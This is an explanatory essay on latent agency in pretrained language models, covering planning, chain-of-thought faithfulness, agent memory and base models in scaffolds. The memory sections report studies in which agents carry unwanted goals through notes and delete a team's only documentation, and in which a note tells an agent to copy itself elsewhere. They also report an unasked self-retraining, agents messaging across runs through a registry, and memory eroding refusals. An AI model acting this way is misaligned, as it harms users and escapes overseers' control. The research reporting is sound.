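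The case for external checking has held up better. No language model guarantees that its plan is valid, and Corrêa and colleagues used a checking program to decide which plans were. Conventional planners also need much less computation, often seconds on a single processor, and are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), also from Kambhampati's group, found that a checker improved o1's results too. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline built around the formal language of conventional planners raised GPT-5-mini's average on four PlanBench domains from 77% to 92%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without the pipeline.

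### Whether models use the steps they write

A chain of thought could be a procedure that the model carries out, with each step supplying a result that later steps need. It could also be a cue, in which case text that looks like careful reasoning makes the model more likely to produce an answer it could have found without the reasoning, much as a transcript format gets a base model to reply.

There is some evidence for each. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), which mainly argues for the first view, notes that a chain of thought can help even when the worked examples in the prompt contain incorrect reasoning. This is easier to explain if the examples are cues. On the other side, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that the written steps helped mainly by storing intermediate results. Removing everything except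 numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on accuracy. Replacing intermediate numbers with special tokens that no reader could interpret improved accuracy on long multiplication, but reduced it on another kind of problem where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

In a more extreme experiment, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 examples to find routes through mazes of 30 × 30 squares. One network saw only mazes and their routes. A second also saw a trace for each maze, listing the squares that a standard search algorithm called A* examined before finding the route. A third saw the same traces shuffled, so that each maze came with its own correct route but a different maze's trace.

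The network without traces solved 10% of new mazes, the one with correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one with shuffled traces solved 83.3%. In a second pair of networks, trained on mazes with loops, the one with shuffled traces solved 89.1%, even though none of its traces were valid for the maze it was solving. The one with correct traces solved 56.2%.

Reinforcement learning made the networks more accurate without making their traces more reliable. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

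The extra sequential computation from writing doesn't explain why the shuffled traces work, because a trace of a different maze contains no partial results for later passes to build on. The extra tokens may still help by giving the network more places to compute in parallel. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that they act as an addition to the prompt that makes the problem more like the training data. They also found that accuracy fell when they shuffled some of the traces and recovered as they shuffled more, so consistency seems to matter more than correctness.

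The experiment shows that irrelevant steps can help, but it doesn't show that relevant steps do nothing. In the digit-counting task, probes couldn't predict the answer until the model had written out almost the whole count, which suggests that the model was carrying out a procedure. Models probably do both, depending on whether the task needs a long chain of results.

The two findings are compatible if, as *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes, the written tokens are the state of a computation, passed from one forward pass to the next. The network need not use these tokens according to their English meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues go further and think it unwise to rely on reading chains of thought to keep AI systems safe. Experiments on small networks solving mazes are not enough to establish that. If a task needs many dependent steps, the model still has to write the intermediate results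 in the text, though a person might not be able to read them.

### Ability, room to compute and training

A model that has to answer immediately lacks room to compute, which explains some of the early failures but not GPT-4's. Prompting GPT-4 to write out every state gave it plenty of room, yet its Blocksworld score rose by only about one percentage point.

Training made a much bigger difference. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Kambhampati's group guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with reinforcement learning added. If so, roughly the same pretrained network produced both scores. The improvement from GPT-4.1, which solved 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, to GPT-5 is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for only the plan. That left GPT-4.1 little room to reason, whereas GPT-5 could reason before it answered.

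There is also evidence that much of the ability existed before this training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained to reason. They used the trained model to decide when a step such as checking a result was due, then shifted the base model's activations towards that step. For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two while changing about 5–12% of the tokens. The tests were in mathematics, so they are indirect evidence about planning.

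So the main thing missing was probably training to use the room for written reasoning. That doesn't necessarily mean the models could already plan, because a long plan depends heavily on getting each step right. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time will complete a 200-action plan without a mistake only 13% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will succeed 82% of the time. Training that slightly improves each step can therefore look as if it has created a new ability. Room still matters for the hardest problems, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some of the disguised tasks.

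## What models remember and how that limits them

The questioner on LessWrong suspected that weak planning and a lack of memory kept language models from using their agentic abilities. A chain of thought is a kind of memory, but it is useful only within a single session, and much of the work people want agents to do takes longer than that.

### Four kinds of memory

Pretraining stores knowledge in the network's weights, and the context window holds the text of the current session. The scaffold lets the model write to and search an external store, which is a file or database outside the network. Developers can also keep training a network while people use it, so that new experience changes the weights.

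| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Use it in any session, but not add to it or correct it |
| Context window | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Refer back to it and pick up patterns from it |
| External store | Until someone deletes it | Leave facts, plans and instructions for later sessions, which have to find and read them |
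| Weights updated during use | Until later training overwrites it | Act on what it has learned without looking it up |

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares the context window to a person's working memory, the lookup of stored text to a person's memory of particular events, and further training to the gradual learning of facts and skills.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system over a week, with a new session each morning. On Monday the agent finds that one branch writes dates with the day before the month, and corrects them. On Tuesday a manager tells it to keep the old files until the auditors have seen them. If the agent has only its weights and its context window, it won't know either of these things on Wednesday. It may correct the same dates again, turning 3 April into 4 March, and on Friday it may delete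 the old files. It could make that last mistake even if it plans well, because deleting them is a sensible final step for an agent that doesn't know about the auditors.

Keeping the whole week in one session helps only while the text fits in the context window. After that, the scaffold commonly replaces the older text with a summary, which may leave out the manager's instruction. A file of notes that the agent reads every morning would be safer. Herd compares an agent without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which mistakes recur.

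By late 2026, many agents had such notes. The paper *DriftGuard* (November 2026) calls persistent memory a standard component of agents in production. Coding assistants reuse what they have recorded about a company's code, web agents keep their browsing history, and personal assistants store their users' preferences. Nearly all of this information is stored outside the model. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern says that chatbots' memory features are typically simple notes, such as that the user lives in San Francisco. Some context windows held millions of tokens by then, but Gwern points out that this is still too little for all the books and emails a person has read.

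### Whether a model without state can have lasting goals

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that notes don't solve a deeper problem. To say that an agent has goals, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent later, both within and across sessions. Its behaviour must also be reasonably consistent. They think a system built on a language model struggles to meet these conditions, largely because the model is stateless, which means it keeps nothing from one request to the next. In the example, the network that starts work on Wednesday is identical to the one that started on Monday.

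Perrier and Bennett describe external memory as "just another form of context". The network stays the same and receives more text. What it seems to remember depends on how the scaffold selects and shortens that text. If two agents run on the same network and share some of their notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or one. A small change in the wording of the notes may produce quite different behaviour.

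People and companies change too, and we still regard them as agents. Perrier and Bennett answer this objection by arguing that a person persists no matter how anyone describes them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while a language model agent depends on the exact words in its input. They also consider the objection that only function matters, and accept that how serious these problems are is largely an empirical question.

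One could reply that a goal doesn't have to stay in the network if the model can keep it in notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compared language models to the hero of *Memento*, who uses notes to pursue one aim through the whole film.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of sessions. In the first session, the prompt gave the model a goal that its user wouldn't want, and the model lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to carry it out. The second session had an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, and inherited only the notes from the first. In one scenario, the model in the first session treated a folder of documentation as a security risk but couldn't delete anything, so it left a note. In the next session, the model was supposed to save some changes to the code, but it deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy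 of the documentation.

The researchers tested 11 models on 20 scenarios, running each combination eight times. When the first prompt stated the goal openly, the agent carried it out in the second session in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the agent cared about, this happened in 18% of runs, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without either prompt, no model pursued the goal. A goal could also pass from one company's model to another's, and in several trials it persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

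These percentages show that a few lines of text can carry a goal to a network that would not otherwise have pursued it. They don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour, and some of the open prompts hinted that the goal should be carried into later sessions. Something similar happened outside such experiments in July 2026, when agents in separate runs of a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used an internal software registry as a message board, and later agents built on the notes they found there.

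It is less clear that the second session had a goal in the full sense. It attempted the unwanted action in 72% of runs when it had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs when the circumstances were wrong. An agent that cared about the outcome should have waited more often, so in some runs the model was probably just following a note. Perrier and Bennett are right that the network itself keeps nothing, but if we count the notes as part of the agent, the agent can have a goal that lasts for months.

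### Errors of memory and errors of planning

Agents seem to fail more through faulty actions and planning than through forgetting, which suggests that missing memory is not the main thing holding them back. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Language models sorted 6,967 of the labelled mistakes into ten families. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of these mistakes and faulty planning 24.0%. Memory was one of the eight families that made up the remaining 31%.

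Counting mistakes understates the importance of memory, because earlier mistakes cause many of the later ones. Only 35% of the faulty actions were new errors, not caused by an earlier one, compared with 74% of the memory faults and 69% of the reasoning faults. Still, the first mistake in a run was most often in reasoning or planning. The software and computer runs averaged around 30 steps, so they are weak evidence of what happens in runs that last a week.

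The percentages also make the two kinds of error look more distinct than they are. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that a planning failure can result from a forgotten constraint. If the model deleted the files before the audit because it had forgotten the manager's instruction, the deletion would look like bad planning in Friday's log, but an explicit list of the manager's constraints might fix the problem when more training in planning wouldn't.

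A model can have the right records and still use them badly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a test of 306 questions in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash always received the records it needed. It failed 36 of them, and two other models judged that 16 of those failures came from relying on outdated information. Human annotators tended to give this diagnosis less often. In the example, if the manager had allowed the deletion on Thursday and then withdrawn permission an hour later, the notes would contain both messages and the agent might act on the earlier one.

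Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list and all the earlier totals stayed in the context window, so the model could read everything it needed to remember.

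Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model has a fixed probability *p* of getting each turn right, its chance of an unbroken run falls to one half after about

ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

turns. For *p* = 0.99 this is 69 turns. The models fell short of this because their accuracy got worse as they went on.

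Either the length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain that. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that all were correct or a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is roughly what we should expect of a network trained to continue documents, because a page full of wrong sums is evidence that its writer is bad at sums.

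This is nearly the opposite of the problem the questioner described. The models had a complete record, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from it reduced the effect. Letting a model reason before each answer also helped. Qwen3 models trained to reason stayed accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of their reinforcement learning or because they no longer looked back at their earlier answers.

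Real agents show a similar pattern. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning is probably only part of the reason, since a wrong step can also leave the files in a bad state, and mistakes cluster in harder tasks.

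In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a count reliably when they wrote it down and read it back at each step. Blocks of added text damaged the count far more than the handling of each item. An agent's notes may therefore work best if they are short and up to date.

### Learning on the job

An agent can use a note to recall which branch writes its dates differently, but it is harder to see how notes could turn a novice into an expert. This has led to a dispute about continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill after training.

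One argument on LessWrong holds that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning. In its example, a program learns an Atari game from scratch, changing its weights over a million rounds of play. We train a second network to predict the program's moves at every stage, then freeze the second network's weights. The frozen network may play like the beginner or the expert, depending on which record of play we show it. But to imitate the improvement, it would have to reproduce, in its activations alone, what the program did by changing its weights a million times. Similarly, a model might write like someone before or after a month of studying new mathematics without being able to do that month's learning itself.

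The coin game described earlier is a partial counterexample, since a network with fixed weights could identify which coin it was facing. But its training games included both coins. Gwern thinks the same limit applies to large models, and describes learning from the context window as locating an old answer rather than learning a new one. On this view, the examples in a prompt help the model identify which familiar problem it has been given. If pretraining covered nothing similar, the model may fail however many examples the prompt contains.

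Gwern complains that corrections to a frozen model don't last. Someone who spends an hour correcting the model has to do it again in the next session, unless they put the corrections into the instructions, where they take up space and may have unwanted effects.

Some people reply that an agent which records new facts in a database and uses them later is learning, even if its weights don't change. That seems right for facts. Defenders of the argument answer that skill is different, because no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of someone with twenty years' experience in a field.

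A stronger reply is that developers could let a model work something out in its context window, train it on the result, and repeat. The defenders accept that this might work, but say the learning would then come from the program that updates the weights, not from imitation. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. Gwern thinks that using large models and mixing some old data into the new largely solves this, but notes that models often make worse use of facts they were fine-tuned on than of the same facts in the context window. Gwern has founded a company to build models that keep training on one person's data, and so has a stake in the answer.

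The argument about imitation is persuasive, but it concerns growth over years more than the pursuit of a goal over a week. An agent moving customer records needs to know about the dates and the auditors, and it can get both from notes. Without continual learning, it will do better on the next such project only as far as its notes help.

### How memory can change an agent's goals

Herd expects employers to want agents that remember what they have worked out, and worries that this could change the agents' goals after training and testing are over. A new belief can change how someone acts on values they already have, as when a child becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, an agent trained to avoid harming people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, save that conclusion, and apply the rule differently from then on. It would be hard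 to block such conclusions without also blocking useful ones. Herd doesn't claim to know whether this kind of reflection would make an agent's values better or worse.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that an AI that at first rarely or never schemes against its developers might later do so consistently because of what accumulates in its long-term memory.

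When Herd wrote in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of programming problems three times and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context window, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before, although its weights hadn't changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The saved advice on solving programming problems may have made writing the requested code a more likely continuation than refusing, without the agent coming to any new view about harm.

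In another of their experiments, seven leading models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with their outcomes. In one case, a model acting as a medical assistant had records showing good results from reassurance, and it advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had worked before but were bad for the people involved in more than 60% of the 40 cases. They never took such actions without the records. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand to be misleading, the difference between the results with and without them is more informative than the 60% figure.

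A user's ordinary preferences can also affect how agents handle unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes that a user was impatient, careful with money or fond of risk, then gave agents tasks to which these traits were irrelevant. The notes degraded the settings the agents chose for their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memories.

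Updating the weights carries a similar risk. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on problems it had generated itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes an experiment in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to.

These studies mostly show that memory changes what an agent does. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term goal drift only for cases where accumulated biases in memory move an agent away from its original instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, but messages from stakeholders pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The researchers measured drift as roughly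 the share of the money invested in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, but the newer models kept to it for 30 steps with hardly any deviation. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its record in their context windows. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal.

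In a further test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its instructions to favour emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The record of their earlier actions evidently influenced them more than the new instructions did. A developer who corrects an agent's instructions but leaves its history in place may therefore find that its goal hasn't changed.

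These experiments show that saved text can override both training and instructions, which is the part of Herd's argument that depends on how these systems work. None of them reproduces Herd's central case, in which an agent reaches a new value by reasoning and keeps it. Shao and colleagues' agents repeated what had worked, Menon and colleagues' agents continued a record, and Das and colleagues supplied the unwanted values themselves.

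Memory can also preserve a correction. In one trial by Das and colleagues, the inherited note told the agent to copy itself to an outside computer. In the eleventh of the unrelated sessions, the agent recognised the note as malicious and added a warning to the memory, and the goal did not persist after that.

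## Tools, action loops and tests of pretrained models as agents

An agent that reads a note about deleting a folder can act on it only if a scaffold runs its commands. Scaffolds also allow a fairly direct test of the questioner's idea. Researchers can connect a base model to tools and see whether it completes a task that takes many steps. If it does so without further training, it already had some agency after pretraining.

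### The action loop

A scaffold turns answers into actions by repeatedly asking the model for the next command. Let *x* be the text so far, which begins with a description of the task. The model writes a command *a*, the scaffold runs it on a computer and collects the result *o*, and the text becomes

*x* + *a* + *o*

where the plus signs mean joining pieces of text end to end. The scaffold then calls the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model writes a command that means "finished", or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

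Suppose a user reports that a small program crashes when it averages an empty list, and wants it to return zero instead. On the first turn, the model writes a command that searches the files for the word "average". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, which is that nothing matched. On the second turn, the model searches for "mean" and finds a line in a file called stats.py that divides the sum of a list by its length. On the third turn, it changes this line to return zero when the list is empty. On the fourth turn, it runs the program's tests, and all 14 pass. The model then writes the command to submit its work.

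A chatbot could have given any of these commands in answer to a question. A person could ask how to find the faulty line, copy the command into a terminal, paste the result back and ask what to do next. The scaffold only automates the copying and pasting. But the loop does supply feedback that pretraining lacks. For example, the model searched for "mean" only because its search for "average" had failed.

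### From GPT-3 to AutoGPT

In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI letting outside programmers use GPT-3, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself, but useful agents did not appear until years later.

ReAct, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google published in 2022, made the loop work much better. They gave PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results. In a text game about household chores, which they hadn't trained it to play, PaLM completed 71% of the tasks in the best trial, compared with at most 45% when the examples contained actions but no thoughts.

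Toolformer (Meta, 2023) taught a smaller base model when to use a tool. The model inserted calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text, and a program ran each call and checked whether the result made the next words easier to predict. In an invented example, a sentence says that a shop sold 312 of its 480 lamps, or 65%. If the model gives "65" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator's result and 0.9 with it, the result lowers the loss from 3.0 to 0.1. The researchers kept the calls that helped enough and trained the model on text containing them.

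So a network can learn to use tools just because they help it predict text. But Toolformer couldn't use the result of one call to choose the next, which is the main purpose of the action loop.

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with access to the web, files and a store of notes. A user typed in a goal, and the model divided it into tasks and started on them. The program became famous within weeks, but users found that it often repeated itself, got diverted into side tasks and ran up bills without finishing anything.

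One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to reply to people, so it had little practice at long sequences of its own actions. Its context window was also so small that old results dropped out. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues later measured may have made things worse, since a log full of repeated steps makes another repetition more likely. Companies had good commercial reasons to keep trying. Later models did much better in simpler loops, so the scaffold was evidently not the main thing missing in 2023.

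### Exam questions about agents' work

By 2025, developers wanted to know during pretraining whether a model would make a good agent. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models on real agent tasks, because these models struggle with complex instructions and many turns, so they turned trajectories of successful work into test questions. In some questions, the model sees the first few steps of a software repair and must choose the best next step from a list. In others, it must write the exact next command.

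The scores correlate with later performance. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten base models' scores on these questions with their post-trained versions' results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A solution counts if it passes the project's tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.88 for the software questions and −0.39 for HumanEval, an older test that asks for short, self-contained functions.

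But it is hard to tell what ability APTBench measures. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of its multiple-choice software questions and judged 43% invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was just as good. One question had two identically worded options, only one of which counted as correct. Even valid questions leave much untested, because recognising a sensible next step in someone else's work is easier than doing the work that leads up to it.

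### Six base models in a scaffold

In October 2026, a group that included several of the same researchers ran the test they had considered infeasible a year earlier. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six base models on agent tasks without changing the models' weights. They presented each task as a document for the model to continue and adapted the scaffold accordingly.

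The format resembles the notes and terminal logs that programmers post online. Each step has the heading "Thinking", some free text, and then a command between a pair of tags. When the model writes the closing tag, the scaffold stops it, runs the command and adds the result between another pair of tags.

Every document opened with three steps taken from a post-trained model's attempt at the same task. In these steps, the model typically listed the project's files and looked at a few of them. The researchers checked that the steps didn't contain the solution, and used no more than three because longer openings sometimes did.

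The scaffold also gave hints when a model got stuck. If the model tried to submit its work before changing any source code, the scaffold rejected the submission and returned a message to edit at least one file. If the model kept issuing the same command, the scaffold suggested a different approach. Each hint appeared only once, and the attempt ended if the model made the same mistake again.

Each model attempted every task eight times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers used adapted versions of two common scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

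| Base model | Solved per attempt, SWE-agent | Solved at least once in eight attempts, SWE-agent | Tasks solved all eight times, SWE-agent | Solved per attempt, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 0 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 0 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 41.4% | 4 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 16 | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 67 | 39.2% |
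| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 82 | 37.5% |

To solve one of these tasks, a model has to find the relevant code, work out what is wrong and fix it without breaking anything else. The best base models did this in more than a third of their attempts. The models also had some success at command-line work (12.5% to 26.7%) and at answering hard questions by searching documents (14.6% to 29.4%). These results are the best evidence so far for the questioner's first claim.

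The models may have remembered some of the solutions, since the tasks come from public projects whose fixes were online before developers trained these models. Qin and colleagues checked whether the models looked for answers on the internet during the test, and found that they seemed to in only 0.07% of 24,000 attempts. But this check can't detect a fix that a model learned in pretraining.

The format greatly affected how many tasks the models solved. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5 35B solved 33% with the format described above, 27% with tags alone and 22% with headings alone. When the whole exchange had to be in JSON, a strict format for data, it solved only 4%. MiMo-V2.5 fell from 42% to 15%. The weights were the same each time, so a developer who tried only JSON would have badly underestimated what the models could do. GPT-3 had a similar problem in 2020, when it responded to a request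 about the moon landing with more requests.

### Starting without help

The experiment's most obvious weakness is that the borrowed steps came from post-trained models. These steps may have completed part of the task by finding the right file. They also indicated to the network that the document was a log of a competent agent's work.

On the sample of 100 tasks, three steps borrowed from a post-trained model raised Qwen3.5 35B's success rate from 24% to 33% and MiMo-V2.5's from 28% to 42%. The borrowed steps therefore account for roughly a quarter to a third of the successes with help. Borrowing from a different post-trained model changed the scores by at most three percentage points. Qwen3.5 35B and MiMo-V2.5 were the two strongest of the six models, and the weaker ones may have depended more on the help.

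Yu and colleagues got much worse results when they gave six base models only a description of the task. Five of them, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified. The post-trained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 80.6%. The sixth base model, Qwen3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its familiarity with the format of agents' transcripts rather than to greater programming skill.

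The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. Qwen3.5 35B is the only model that both groups ran on whole tasks, and its scores without borrowed steps were similar, at 20% and 24%. It remains unclear whether DeepSeek's base model would have done well in the other group's format.

Yu and colleagues describe failures that we should expect from a network that continues documents. In one test, nearly half of a model's outputs continued in prose when they should have contained a command. More than half of those made up a tool's result or a message from the user. For a base model, the tool's result is just the next part of the document, so writing it is a good prediction. When the researchers wrote the start of the command and left the model to complete it, the share of outputs that the scaffold could run rose from 27% to 50%.

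They also tested whether a base model could finish a task that a better agent had started. They took successful attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and found the first step in each after which the project's tests passed. They handed the task to the base model just before that step, told it that the investigation was complete, and gave it three steps to finish.

The DeepSeek-V4-Pro base model solved no tasks from the start, but when it took over partway from a stronger agent, it solved 68% of 98 SWE-bench tasks at least once in eight tries. It also solved 37.5% of 120 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark with tasks written from scratch. It could often write the fix but couldn't reach the point where the fix was needed on its own. The stronger agent had already done all the searching, and perhaps some of the editing, so these results show only that the base model can complete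 part of a task.

Yu and colleagues also calculated how probable each base model found the successful step, in bits per byte:

BPB = −log₂ *p* / *B*

Here *p* is the probability of the step's text and *B* is its length in bytes. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.092 and the much weaker Nemotron 3 Nano averaged 0.149. At those rates, a 500-byte step would be nearly 400 million times as probable for Qwen as for Nemotron. Ranking ten base models by this measure on DeepSWE tasks gave almost the same order as ranking their post-trained versions by SWE-bench Verified score, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

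This is some evidence that post-training builds on what the base model already has. It isn't conclusive, because ten models is a small sample, and a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too.

### One training run, stage by stage

The training data are a bigger problem than the borrowed steps. Outsiders mostly don't know what data the six models were trained on, which may have included trajectories of other AI agents. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters solved about three times as many tasks per attempt as the older Qwen3 model with 30 billion. A change in the training data might explain this improvement, which can't be due to size.

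Qin and colleagues could study this because they had trained their own 30-billion-parameter model and knew what went into it. They ran the same test on versions saved during training.

| Stage of training | What was new | Longest training text | Solved per attempt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better general data, questions and answers, instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.2% |
| 3 | The first agent trajectories, and longer texts | 32,000 tokens | 27.3% |
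| 4 | Still longer texts | 128,000 tokens | 30.0% |
| 5 | Still longer texts | 256,000 tokens | 30.7% |

The 10.2% is the least confounded figure available for how much agency a recent model can acquire without training on agents' trajectories, but the model had already been trained on instruction data and the test used the borrowed steps.

By the end of stage 2, about 97% of the model's commands to the scaffold were valid, up from 80% at the end of stage 1. But only 36% of its attempts produced a patch (a set of code changes) that could be applied to the project. In stage 3 this rose to 64%, and the model edited code and ran tests more often and got stuck in loops less. It had already mastered the format, so most of the improvement came from doing the work better.

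The trajectories and the longer texts were added to the training data together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. At stage 2, the model had trained only on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to extend its context window artificially for the test. A log of 30 steps can easily exceed 8,000 tokens. If the longer texts caused most of the jump, the model already had the ability but lacked the memory to use it fully, as the questioner suspected. If the trajectories caused it, the model learned the ability from them.

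### Base and post-trained models compared

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5 35B, base | Qwen3.5 35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70% | 79% | 62% | 96% |
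| Ran tests | 86% | 97% | 77% | 99.8% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Submitted the work explicitly | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended without any changes | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models ran tests in most of their attempts, but they were only about half as likely as the post-trained models to revise their code after a test failed. They also seldom signaled that they had finished. Qin and colleagues conclude that base models already do several of the things an agent does, and that post-trained models do them more reliably.

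Post-training may have done more than make MiMo-V2.5 more reliable. The post-trained version solved 74% of the tasks in a single attempt, while the base model solved only 59% at least once in eight attempts. Reliability better explains the results for Qwen3.5 35B, whose base model solved 56% at least once in eight attempts and whose post-trained version solved 49% per attempt.

The comparison isn't controlled. The post-trained models used the original SWE-agent scaffold, without the borrowed steps or the special format, and changing the scaffold can change a score a great deal. Yu and colleagues also list a different score for the post-trained Qwen3.5 35B, 69.2% rather than 49.4%. The base model had already reached about 70% of the post-trained score in one set of numbers, and about 30% in the other, where it had less help.

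Qin and colleagues ran one fairer comparison, giving four base models the same brief supervised fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Qwen3 30B improved from 7.4% to 19.6%, and Gemma 4 from 7.1% to 18.7%, but Qwen3.5 35B improved only from 34.2% to 37.5%. The weaker models could already solve nearly a quarter of the tasks occasionally before this training, so it may largely have made rare successes more common. The stronger model may have gained so little because it had already been trained on similar tasks.

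### Teaching agency before post-training

Many developers now deliberately add agent trajectories before post-training, as the K2 Team did. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe how NVIDIA does this in midtraining. They note that pretraining data usually contain almost no interactions between agents and their tools. Their midtraining data are mostly whole software projects, proposed changes and their discussion, and logs. About 10% are agent trajectories.

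In one experiment, the researchers compared versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that differed in midtraining but then received the same fine-tuning. The version without midtraining solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens without the trajectories raised this to 60.5%, and midtraining on the same number of tokens with them raised it to 63.5%.

Both midtrained versions had been trained on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so the trajectories seem to have mattered more than the length of the text. This suggests, though only weakly, that trajectories also mattered in stage 3 of the other group's training run. The fine-tuning also used long texts and consisted largely of trajectories, which gave the versions without them a chance to catch up. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

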